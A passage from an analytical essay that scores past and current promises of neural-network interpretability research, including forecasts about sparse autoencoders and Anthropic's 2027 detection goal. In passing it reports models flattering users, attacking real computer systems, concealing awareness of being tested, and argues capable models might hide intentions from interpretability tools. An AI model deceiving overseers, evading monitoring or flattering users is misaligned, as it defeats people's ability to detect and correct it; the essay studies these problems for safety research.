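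| 13 | Generated images show causes better than photographs | Not kept | Photographs helped people as much or more |
| 14 | Researchers can predict the effect of editing circuits | Partly kept | Hand-built curve detectors worked, but graphs of a language model gave insight on only a quarter of prompts |
| 15 | Different networks form similar circuits | Partly kept | Networks learned different methods for modular addition |
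| 16 | Auditors find dangerous behavior before release | Partly kept | Auditors found a planted goal, but searching the training data also worked |
| 17 | Interpretability leads to better model design | Untested | There is no known comparison of models designed with and without it |
| 18 | People gain new knowledge from inside a model | Partly kept | Four chess grandmasters improved, but there was no comparison group |

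The two promises that were kept concern what a method or a model can do, while the two that failed and the two that remain untested concern what people would do or learn.

Some verdicts would change under different rules. TREPAN's test networks were tiny by today's standards, so promise 2 would be only partly kept if "large" meant what it means now. Promise 4 would fail if the discovery had to depend on the network. The theorem about knots would count as a success for promise 18 if any interpretability method qualified, instead of only circuit analysis.

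Promises 1 and 5 conflict, so Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?*, proposed that researchers pursue them separately, ignoring fidelity when they want accurate rules and ignoring accuracy when they want to explain the network.

### Signs visible beforehand

Critics of interpretability have named several warning signs. The next table shows which of these were visible in each program before the main tests or verdicts on it.

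| Sign | Rule extraction, to 1996 | Saliency maps, to 2017 | Feature visualization, to 2017 | Circuit analysis, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success judged by appearance | No, but tree size stood in for readability | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| No named task | No | For some methods | Yes | Yes |
| No simple baseline | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| No test on a random network | Yes, but it mattered less | Yes | Yes | Yes |
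| One neuron assumed to mean one thing | In methods that read the weights | No | Mostly | No, researchers reported exceptions |
| Results only on small models | Yes | No | Mostly one image classifier | Mostly one image classifier |

Random networks mattered less for rule extraction because fidelity directly measures how closely the rules match the network, so rules that closely match a random network are also faithful.

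Work on saliency maps showed the first sign most openly. The SmoothGrad paper says that there were no correct answers to compare its maps with, so it follows earlier work in evaluating them qualitatively. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) quotes this passage and concludes that nobody had evaluated the leading saliency methods quantitatively. That conclusion is too strong, because the Grad-CAM paper had tested whether its maps helped people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

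A missing baseline was probably the most useful warning sign of failure. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with baselines from the start, including a second tree learner that used M-of-N tests, and its advantage on their four tasks still stands. Methods did worse when other researchers had to add the baselines later. Generated images were no better than photographs, and most attribution methods struggled to beat an edge detector at highlighting planted triggers.

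Rule extraction showed the fewest warning signs but still found little use. The signs help predict whether a result will survive a better test, but are little help in predicting whether anyone needs it. Testing only on small models was a weaker sign, because activation patching still worked on a language model with 70 billion weights, although the components it found were harder to explain.

### Warnings given in advance

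In the mid-1990s, Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into rules that were both accurate and compact. "Neural networks are their own best description," he wrote. He used a network with five hidden units that modeled a robot arm, and extracted rules for telling safe positions from ones in which the arm would hit the table. He could prove that each rule held. The first 100 rules covered 47.8% of the possible positions, but even 10,000 covered only 84.4%, because rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe were very narrow. He was largely right about the hidden layers of deep networks, where Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule that was both simple and accurate. His argument did not rule out approximations such as TREPAN's trees, which tolerate some disagreement with the network.

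*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) warned that researchers who tried to satisfy users might produce plausible but misleading explanations. This danger was real, since heatmaps did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased AI even though the maps highlighted irrelevant areas. Lipton also questioned whether people need explanations to trust a model. If trust just means confidence that the model performs well, evidence of its accuracy should be enough.

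Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They described three levels of testing:

- experts doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses
- ordinary people doing a simpler version, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation
- measurements without people, such as the number of conditions in a rule

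"Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" described evaluation by proxy measures, without human subjects, as most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the measure was meaningful. Researchers often skipped those experiments. Companies also skipped them when they relied on the completeness of attribution scores, and so did Google DeepMind's team when it judged sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error.

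Rudin warned that saliency maps could look much the same for every class. In one example, a picture's map for "Siberian husky" was almost identical to its map for "transverse flute". Researchers usually published only the map for the correct class, which hid the problem. The randomization tests supported Rudin's warning for Guided Backpropagation.

Rudin's larger claim was that she had never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. In her project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and correcting the data brought significant gains. This is good support for using readable models on data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records. The case is weaker for images, where she acknowledged that deep learning had major advantages and that interpretability was harder to define. Madsen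 and colleagues argue that neither explaining models after training nor building readable ones has been fruitful. Taken literally, this is too harsh on both approaches, given the knot theorem and the three-rule model that matches COMPAS.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) criticized saliency maps two years after the randomization tests, so that part of the paper analyzed a failure that was already known. The paper also described an earlier warning, a 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which heatmaps did not help people predict an AI's answers to questions about pictures.

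They suspected that studying how selectively single neurons respond to classes was a distraction, and urged researchers to study patterns spread over many neurons. One of their examples was a famous neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network still detected sentiment almost as well. The later shift to sparse autoencoders, which look for directions instead of single neurons, fits their advice. But they also cited a study of language models in which deleting neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting less selective ones, so single neurons were not always a distraction.

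Leavitt and Morcos also wanted predictions that could fail. For example, a researcher could predict that deleting neurons that respond to curves will reduce a network's accuracy on round objects, and that the most selective neurons will matter most. This is stronger than predicting only that such neurons exist, because finding them would not show that the network needs them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that research on causes and mechanisms meets this standard more often than earlier work did. It adds that a claim about a fault in a model is properly testable only if the researcher can identify a stable component, predict what changing it will do, and say in advance what would count as failure.

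### Warnings that proved wrong

Andrews and colleagues warned in their 1995 survey that neural networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain them. Organizations adopted them despite the lack of explanations, though their full potential may still be unrealized. For example, most UK financial firms in the Bank of England's survey used AI without completely understanding it.

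Rudin was too optimistic about explanations in one case. A network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She wrote that this "would never have gone unnoticed" with a readable model, or even an explained one. Experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in 2022 suggest that an explanation might not have revealed the problem, since heatmaps could miss this kind of fault and also raise false alarms.

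DARPA's expectation that explainability would reduce accuracy also proved too pessimistic, at least on some tasks. Rudin had already called it a myth that this trade-off was inevitable.

### Three stages

Chaszczewicz finds the same pattern in research on saliency maps, attention weights and explanations of graph networks, which process items and the links between them:

1. Researchers introduce a method and show that it works in a simple setting, without guarantees that matter for real tasks.
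2. More careful tests reveal its limits.
3. Further tests contradict one another, so nobody can say which version suits which task.

Saliency maps follow this pattern closely. Graph explanations are more interesting because they had numerical tests from the start. In 2019, GNNExplainer tested whether its method could find small patterns, such as a house shape, planted in random graphs. Two years later, Faber and colleagues showed how such a test can mislead. A network might answer "type B" when it detects the type B pattern and "type A" otherwise, without ever looking for the type A pattern. A faithful explanation should then not highlight the type A pattern, but the test would count that as a failure.

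Other researchers found that simple baselines, such as the PageRank algorithm once used to rank web pages, almost always beat the specialized methods on the original test graphs. Later comparisons disagreed about which method was best. One team made a decision tree for choosing a method, but when they tried a new dataset, the tree's recommendations never included the best method.

Even experiments with experts can produce conflicting results. Chaszczewicz compares two studies in which the same group of experts looked for fraudulent transactions. One reported better results with explanations, while the other, with a slightly different setup, found no significant difference.

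The three stages are a useful description but a weak basis for prediction. Almost any method that attracts criticism will go through similar stages, and Chaszczewicz chose three cases that fit. Rule extraction fits less well, because its researchers measured fidelity and used baselines early.

### The dispute over attention

The dispute over attention shows how researchers can reach the third stage without agreeing on what they are testing. Many text models of the 2010s read a sentence with a recurrent network, which processes words in order and produces a list of numbers $h_t$ for each position. An attention layer then combined these lists into a weighted average:

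$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for the model's answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this in two ways. They first compared the attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed a word. For film reviews, the correlation between the weights and the effect of removing each word was only about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They then looked for different weights that gave the same answer. In one negative review, the model gave most weight to "waste", but moving that weight to "was" left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling this review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. One likely reason is that each $h_t$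 already contains information about neighboring words, so several positions can contain the same information. Attention agreed much better with the other measures in simpler models that didn't mix information between words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but rejected the second. They argued that the model had learned its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights by hand for one review did not show that a trained model would ever use the replacements. They also objected that a weighting could be one valid explanation without being the only one.

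They then added the missing baseline, a model that gave every word equal weight. On two news tasks it did almost as well as the original (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so attention could explain little there. For the other tasks, they trained whole models to give similar answers with very different weights. To compare the two sets of weights, they used each in a simpler model that processed each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

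| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Type of anemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contained useful information about which words matter. The alternatives did much worse than the original weights on diabetes and film reviews, but equally well on anemia. Doing well on this test shows that the weights pick out informative words, but not that they explain the original model's answer.

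Later work did not settle whether attention is an explanation. Some researchers found that it worked better as one on other kinds of tasks. Others rejected the first test because measures of importance often disagree with one another and none is a reliable standard. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran experiments with people using only tasks where attention agreed with other measures, and still concluded that it was unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. Both the flat claim that attention is not explanation and the earlier habit of treating highlighted words as reasons went too far.

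### How reliable the comparison is

Four programs are too few to establish which signs predict failure. Suppose that two of the four failed, and that a sign unrelated to failure appeared in two of them at random. There are six possible pairs, so the sign would match the failures exactly one time in six. With six such signs, the chance that at least one matches exactly is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^6 \approx 0.67$$

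The programs were not independent either. Olah worked on both feature visualization and circuits, often with the same image classifier. Been Kim co-wrote the 2017 call for better evaluation, the randomization tests and the theorem on attribution. If these researchers shared a blind spot, it would affect several rows and columns of the table.

The signs also come largely from critics who already knew that some methods had disappointed and had less reason to look for the same signs in successful work. Two successes allow a limited check of the signs. The factory experiment had a named task and a comparison group without heatmaps, and the mathematicians who studied knots could prove or refute the ideas they got from the network. But many experiments with equally clear tasks showed almost no benefit, so naming a task is not enough to make a method useful.

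Sparse autoencoders are a fairer test because they became popular after critics had published these warnings. They showed several of the same signs, including weak baselines, and then did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, as the warnings would have led us to expect. They did better in the auditing game.

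## Forecasting current interpretability research

Researchers in the earlier programs rarely attached a deadline or a probability to their promises, so judging those promises takes a lot of interpretation. More recently, a few people have made forecasts about circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, and these forecasts are easier to score. Anthropic has also set a goal for 2027.

### Casper's ten predictions

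On May 5, 2024, Stephen Casper, whose team had planted hidden triggers in an image classifier, made ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper, which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, appeared later that month. In *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research*, Casper (2024) judged that the first three predictions had come true and the other seven had not. His probabilities appear in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold.

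| No. | What the paper would include | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Turning hand-picked features up or down changes the output | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3 | A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
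| 5 | A model does badly on unfamiliar inputs, and so loses hidden harmful abilities, while the autoencoder is active | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6 | Researchers find and fix a harmful behavior that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7 | Researchers find and fix a fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8 | Large reconstruction errors reveal unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
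| 9 | Researchers train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 10 | Researchers make edits that they did not choose to suit the features | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The last column is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For the fourth prediction, this is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Casper's Brier score, the average of these errors, is 0.022. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. He did well partly because some questions were easy. As he pointed out in advance, researchers had already published results like the first three.

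Casper also scored the paper against his expectations. For a prediction with probability $p$, the paper gained $1 - p$ points if it came true and lost $p$ points if it didn't. The total was −0.74, because his probabilities added up to 3.74 expected achievements and the paper had three. He concluded that the paper had underperformed. If the ten outcomes were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about one, so −0.74 is only weak evidence for his conclusion.

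The result also depends on the judge. Casper counted the paper's experiments with safety-related features toward prediction 3 but not toward prediction 6, because he required a method that was competitive with the alternatives. If a more generous judge had counted prediction 6 too, Casper's Brier score would have risen to 0.072 and the paper's score would have changed from −0.74 to +0.26. One reader asked whether the paper's steering examples were a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had not chosen the edits in advance or compared them with other ways of changing a model. The 2025 tests, in which autoencoders performed worse than prompts and linear probes, suggest that he was right to require a comparison.

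The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by May 26, 2025, using any model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. In April 2025, Manifold showed a probability of 16%. The question's creator settled it as "no" in June, after inviting objections.

### A critic's review of his own claims

The author of a 2023 essay against almost every proposed benefit of interpretability research reviewed the essay more than a year later. The review gave each claim a range of probabilities that it had been right:

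- *Above 90%*: Interpretability is a poor guide to what future AI systems will be like. Attempts to reverse-engineer language models had also made little progress, and the circuit for choosing a name was still roughly the best example.
- *30–70%*: Whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, another method would probably do it better. Using it to audit a model for deception is out of reach, which the author now thought slightly too strong.
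- *10–30%*: Successful interpretability could do harm by helping developers build more powerful models.
- *Below 10%*: Useful results would be too dangerous to publish.

These ranges don't allow a Brier score, because the essay gave no probabilities in advance and the author was grading claims that were still in dispute. The author had become more optimistic mainly because sparse autoencoders worked better than expected. That change came shortly before the 2025 contests, so it may have been premature.

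### Yudkowsky's open question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety known for his pessimism, will judge the Manifold question *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. The answer is "yes" only if someone finds a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006, before the rise of deep learning. Facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower don't count, nor do map coordinates or older statistical methods such as linear regression. Yudkowsky wants to know whether anyone can explain part of what lets language models do things that older programs could not, such as hold a realistic conversation.

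In May 2026 the probability on the site was 26%. The squared error of that forecast will be about 0.07 if the answer is "no" and about 0.55 if it is "yes". Most of the findings about language models described so far would probably not qualify, because a program in 2006 could have stored the facts that lead from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and psychologists already knew that people behave differently when someone is watching them. But the criterion is a matter of judgment, so traders are also betting on what Yudkowsky will think.

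### Anthropic's goal for 2027

The most important current forecast is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he gave no probability. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he compared to having an MRI scan. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates reliable diagnosis could come too late.

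Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems", and "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. He gave some idea of the scope by saying that the scan should have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that allow jailbreaks.

A fair test would need models with known faults. Suppose an outside group prepares 20 models with one planted fault each and mixes them with 20 sound models. If auditors using only interpretability had a 50% chance of finding each fault, they would have about a 2% chance of finding 15 or more, so finding 15 would be good evidence that they can detect "most" faults of this kind. The sound models would show how often the auditors raise false alarms, and a second team that only talks to the models would provide a baseline. The planted faults might still be easier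 to find than real ones.

Anthropic has set at least one other safety goal that was much easier to score. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a plan to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined participants in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. The goal had a deadline of January 1, 2027, a specified comparison and a stated confidence level of "moderate". Anthropic reported that it met the goal in October 2026, though this was the company's own assessment.

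### Progress up to December 2026

When Amodei set the goal, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so these were probably at most about 3% of the total. Since then, the strongest evidence of progress has come from audits.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. The first copy describes an activation from the original model in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately.

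They used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It helped them diagnose unwanted behavior and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to the model's training data, which semantic search had needed in the 2025 auditing game. The method's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

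In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether single neurons could do some of the same work without extra training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had tried to make forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An ordinary test of the model's answers could miss this, so it is a good example of a problem worth looking for inside a model.

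Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities during the year. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team, which used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with this trend, arguing that researchers are still finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that full understanding would make it much easier to work out what a model is doing.

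One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that models have misbehaved in practice, for example by attacking real computer systems, and someone has to find out why. Investigations of this misbehavior begin after people have noticed it, so they are better evidence that interpretability can explain problems than that it can detect them.

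By December 2026, interpretability had helped auditors find some problems, including some that models did not mention. But no known test had measured what share of a model's problems interpretability finds, so Anthropic is very unlikely to meet the goal by January 1, 2027.

### The case for doubt

Neel Nanda, who studied the modular-addition network and later helped write *A Pragmatic Vision*, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability would not be reliable enough to rule out deception.

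The first premise is that current methods miss things. Superposition spreads features over many neurons, sparse autoencoders make errors, and researchers may misread the features they find or explain only a fraction of the behavior. The limited success of attribution graphs strongly supports this premise.

The second premise is that progress is hard to measure, because nobody knows what is really going on inside a model and researchers have to rely on proxies. Planted faults partly solve this problem.

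Nanda's third premise is that a capable system might learn to hide its intentions from the tools. This premise is the hardest to test because today's models may not be able to hide their intentions. If he is right, Anthropic could meet its goal of detecting most problems and still be in danger. A method that detects 90% of problems would meet that goal, but the other 10% could include the deceptive behavior that a model is trying to conceal. Nanda still wanted researchers to use interpretability as one layer of defense among several.

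Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly the same year that large networks were too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person could follow, and that more than a decade of research had produced little practical benefit. The first claim is a good reason to doubt that people will ever understand a whole model, but detecting a problem may require much less, as linear probes show. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves preferred to study broad patterns of activation. Their second claim is too strong if it covers interpretability in general, given the theorem about knots, but it is more accurate for attempts to reverse-engineer language models.

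### The case for optimism

In August 2025, Potts replied to several common objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, including the objection that good models are too complex to explain. Potts pointed out that people built these networks and that they are closed, deterministic systems, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment exactly. This makes the network easier to study, but it doesn't guarantee that an explanation will be short enough for a person to use.

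Another objection is that engineers need results, not theories. Potts answered that theories eventually lead to new techniques, just as genetics has helped epidemiologists. He also argued that interpretability had already improved models. Zeiler and Fergus used their analysis of an image network to find a better one. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for some language models.

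These are the best examples so far to support the promise that interpretability would help developers design better models (claim 17), though they are not controlled comparisons. Potts also defined interpretability very broadly, to include any informal analysis of how networks learn and behave. Under that definition, it is hard to imagine an improvement that did not depend on interpretability.

Potts was reluctant to dismiss the field because people had once dismissed neural networks and number theory too. This is a weak basis for a forecast, since he listed only subjects that later succeeded. To estimate how often dismissed subjects succeed, we would also need to count the ones that never did.

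Potts conceded the objection most relevant to Amodei's goal, that interpretability was not yet helping with safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter users excessively. People noticed this from the model's behavior, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Potts would have felt more convinced if interpretability had played a meaningful part. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for later.

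Nanda and Potts therefore disagreed less about the near term than their titles suggest. Both thought interpretability was worth pursuing, and neither expected it to make a model safe by itself soon. The month after Potts wrote, Anthropic published its experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which gave him part of the success story he was missing.

### A base rate from past promises

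A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. The 18 promises of the earlier programs give a rough base rate for Amodei's goal. Two were kept, 12 were partly kept, two were not kept and two remain untested. A simple estimate of the chance that the next promise will be kept is

$$\frac{\text{kept} + 1}{\text{total} + 2}$$

The extra numbers stand for one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They stop a short run of results from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%.

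If we leave out the untested promises and count only the fully kept ones as successes, the estimate is (2 + 1) / (16 + 2), or 17%. The estimate rises to (8 + 1) / 18, or 50%, if a partly kept promise counts as half a success, and to (14 + 1) / 18, or 83%, if it counts as a full success.

The next step is to adjust for signs that tended to precede failure. Current work looks better in some ways, because researchers have a definite task, use commercial models and sometimes compare their methods with baselines. But Amodei's goal has no agreed measure of success, and developers choose which audits to publish. Nobody knows how much weight these signs deserve, so the table shows the effect of doubling or halving the odds. For example, 17% is odds of 1 to 5, and doubling them gives 2 to 5, or 29%.

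| A partly kept promise counts as | Base rate | If the signs double the odds | If the signs halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure | 17% | 29% | 9% |
| Half a success | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| A success | 83% | 91% | 71% |

The estimate depends much more on the marking rule than on the signs. The strict rule suits Amodei's goal best, because a tool that finds a few problems does not "reliably detect most" of them. The result is similar if the comparison includes only the five earlier promises about people using explanations to judge, predict or correct a system, or to find its faults (claims 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16). None of the five was fully kept, so the estimate is (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 14%.

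Even these figures are probably too high, because researchers had years or decades to fulfill most of the earlier promises, while Amodei allowed 20 to 32 months, depending on what "by 2027" means. A probability of about 10% that Anthropic meets the goal by the end of 2027 seems reasonable. That forecast would have a squared error of 0.01 if Anthropic misses the goal and 0.81 if it succeeds. The probability would be far higher if any useful detection of a serious problem counted as success, since auditors have arguably achieved that already.

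### Is the past a fair guide?

Increased funding is only a modest reason to raise the estimate. Interpretability researchers now have far more money than Craven and Shavlik did. Several major AI companies have interpretability teams, and there are specialized startups and nonprofits. Even with this funding, sparse autoencoders did not outperform linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

Access to the most advanced models is a more important change. Anthropic's researchers can examine a model before release, when a discovery can still affect what the company does. But the models are changing quickly, and a method that works on one may not work on the next. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

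AI agents now do some of the research, which is the biggest difference from the past. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general abilities. All ten already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether an idea had worked. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that such tests are only proxies for real misbehavior, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

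Interpretability often lacks a score that agents could safely try to improve. An agent could easily design an autoencoder with a lower reconstruction error, but Google DeepMind's team had learned little from that measure. Agents should help more with audits of planted faults, where the right answer is known. If such audits became a standard target, progress could be much faster than the base rate implies.

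### Can experts or models judge research in advance?

Expert forecasts would be a better guide than a count of past promises if experts could tell which research would succeed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models agree about proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

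Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion did not help overall, as agreement afterward was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only when the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as guessing. Some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals switched order. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

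The 77% figure describes cases that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear, so it overstates how much experts agree about ordinary proposals. The benchmark's labels also record which proposals experts preferred, not how the research turned out, and a proposal that everyone liked might have produced nothing useful. In 2017, for example, experts might well have agreed in favoring saliency maps.

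*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a different standard: what researchers went on to publish. AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with human papers from 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people pursued, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so these were probably weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Publication does not prove success either, as the history of interpretability shows.
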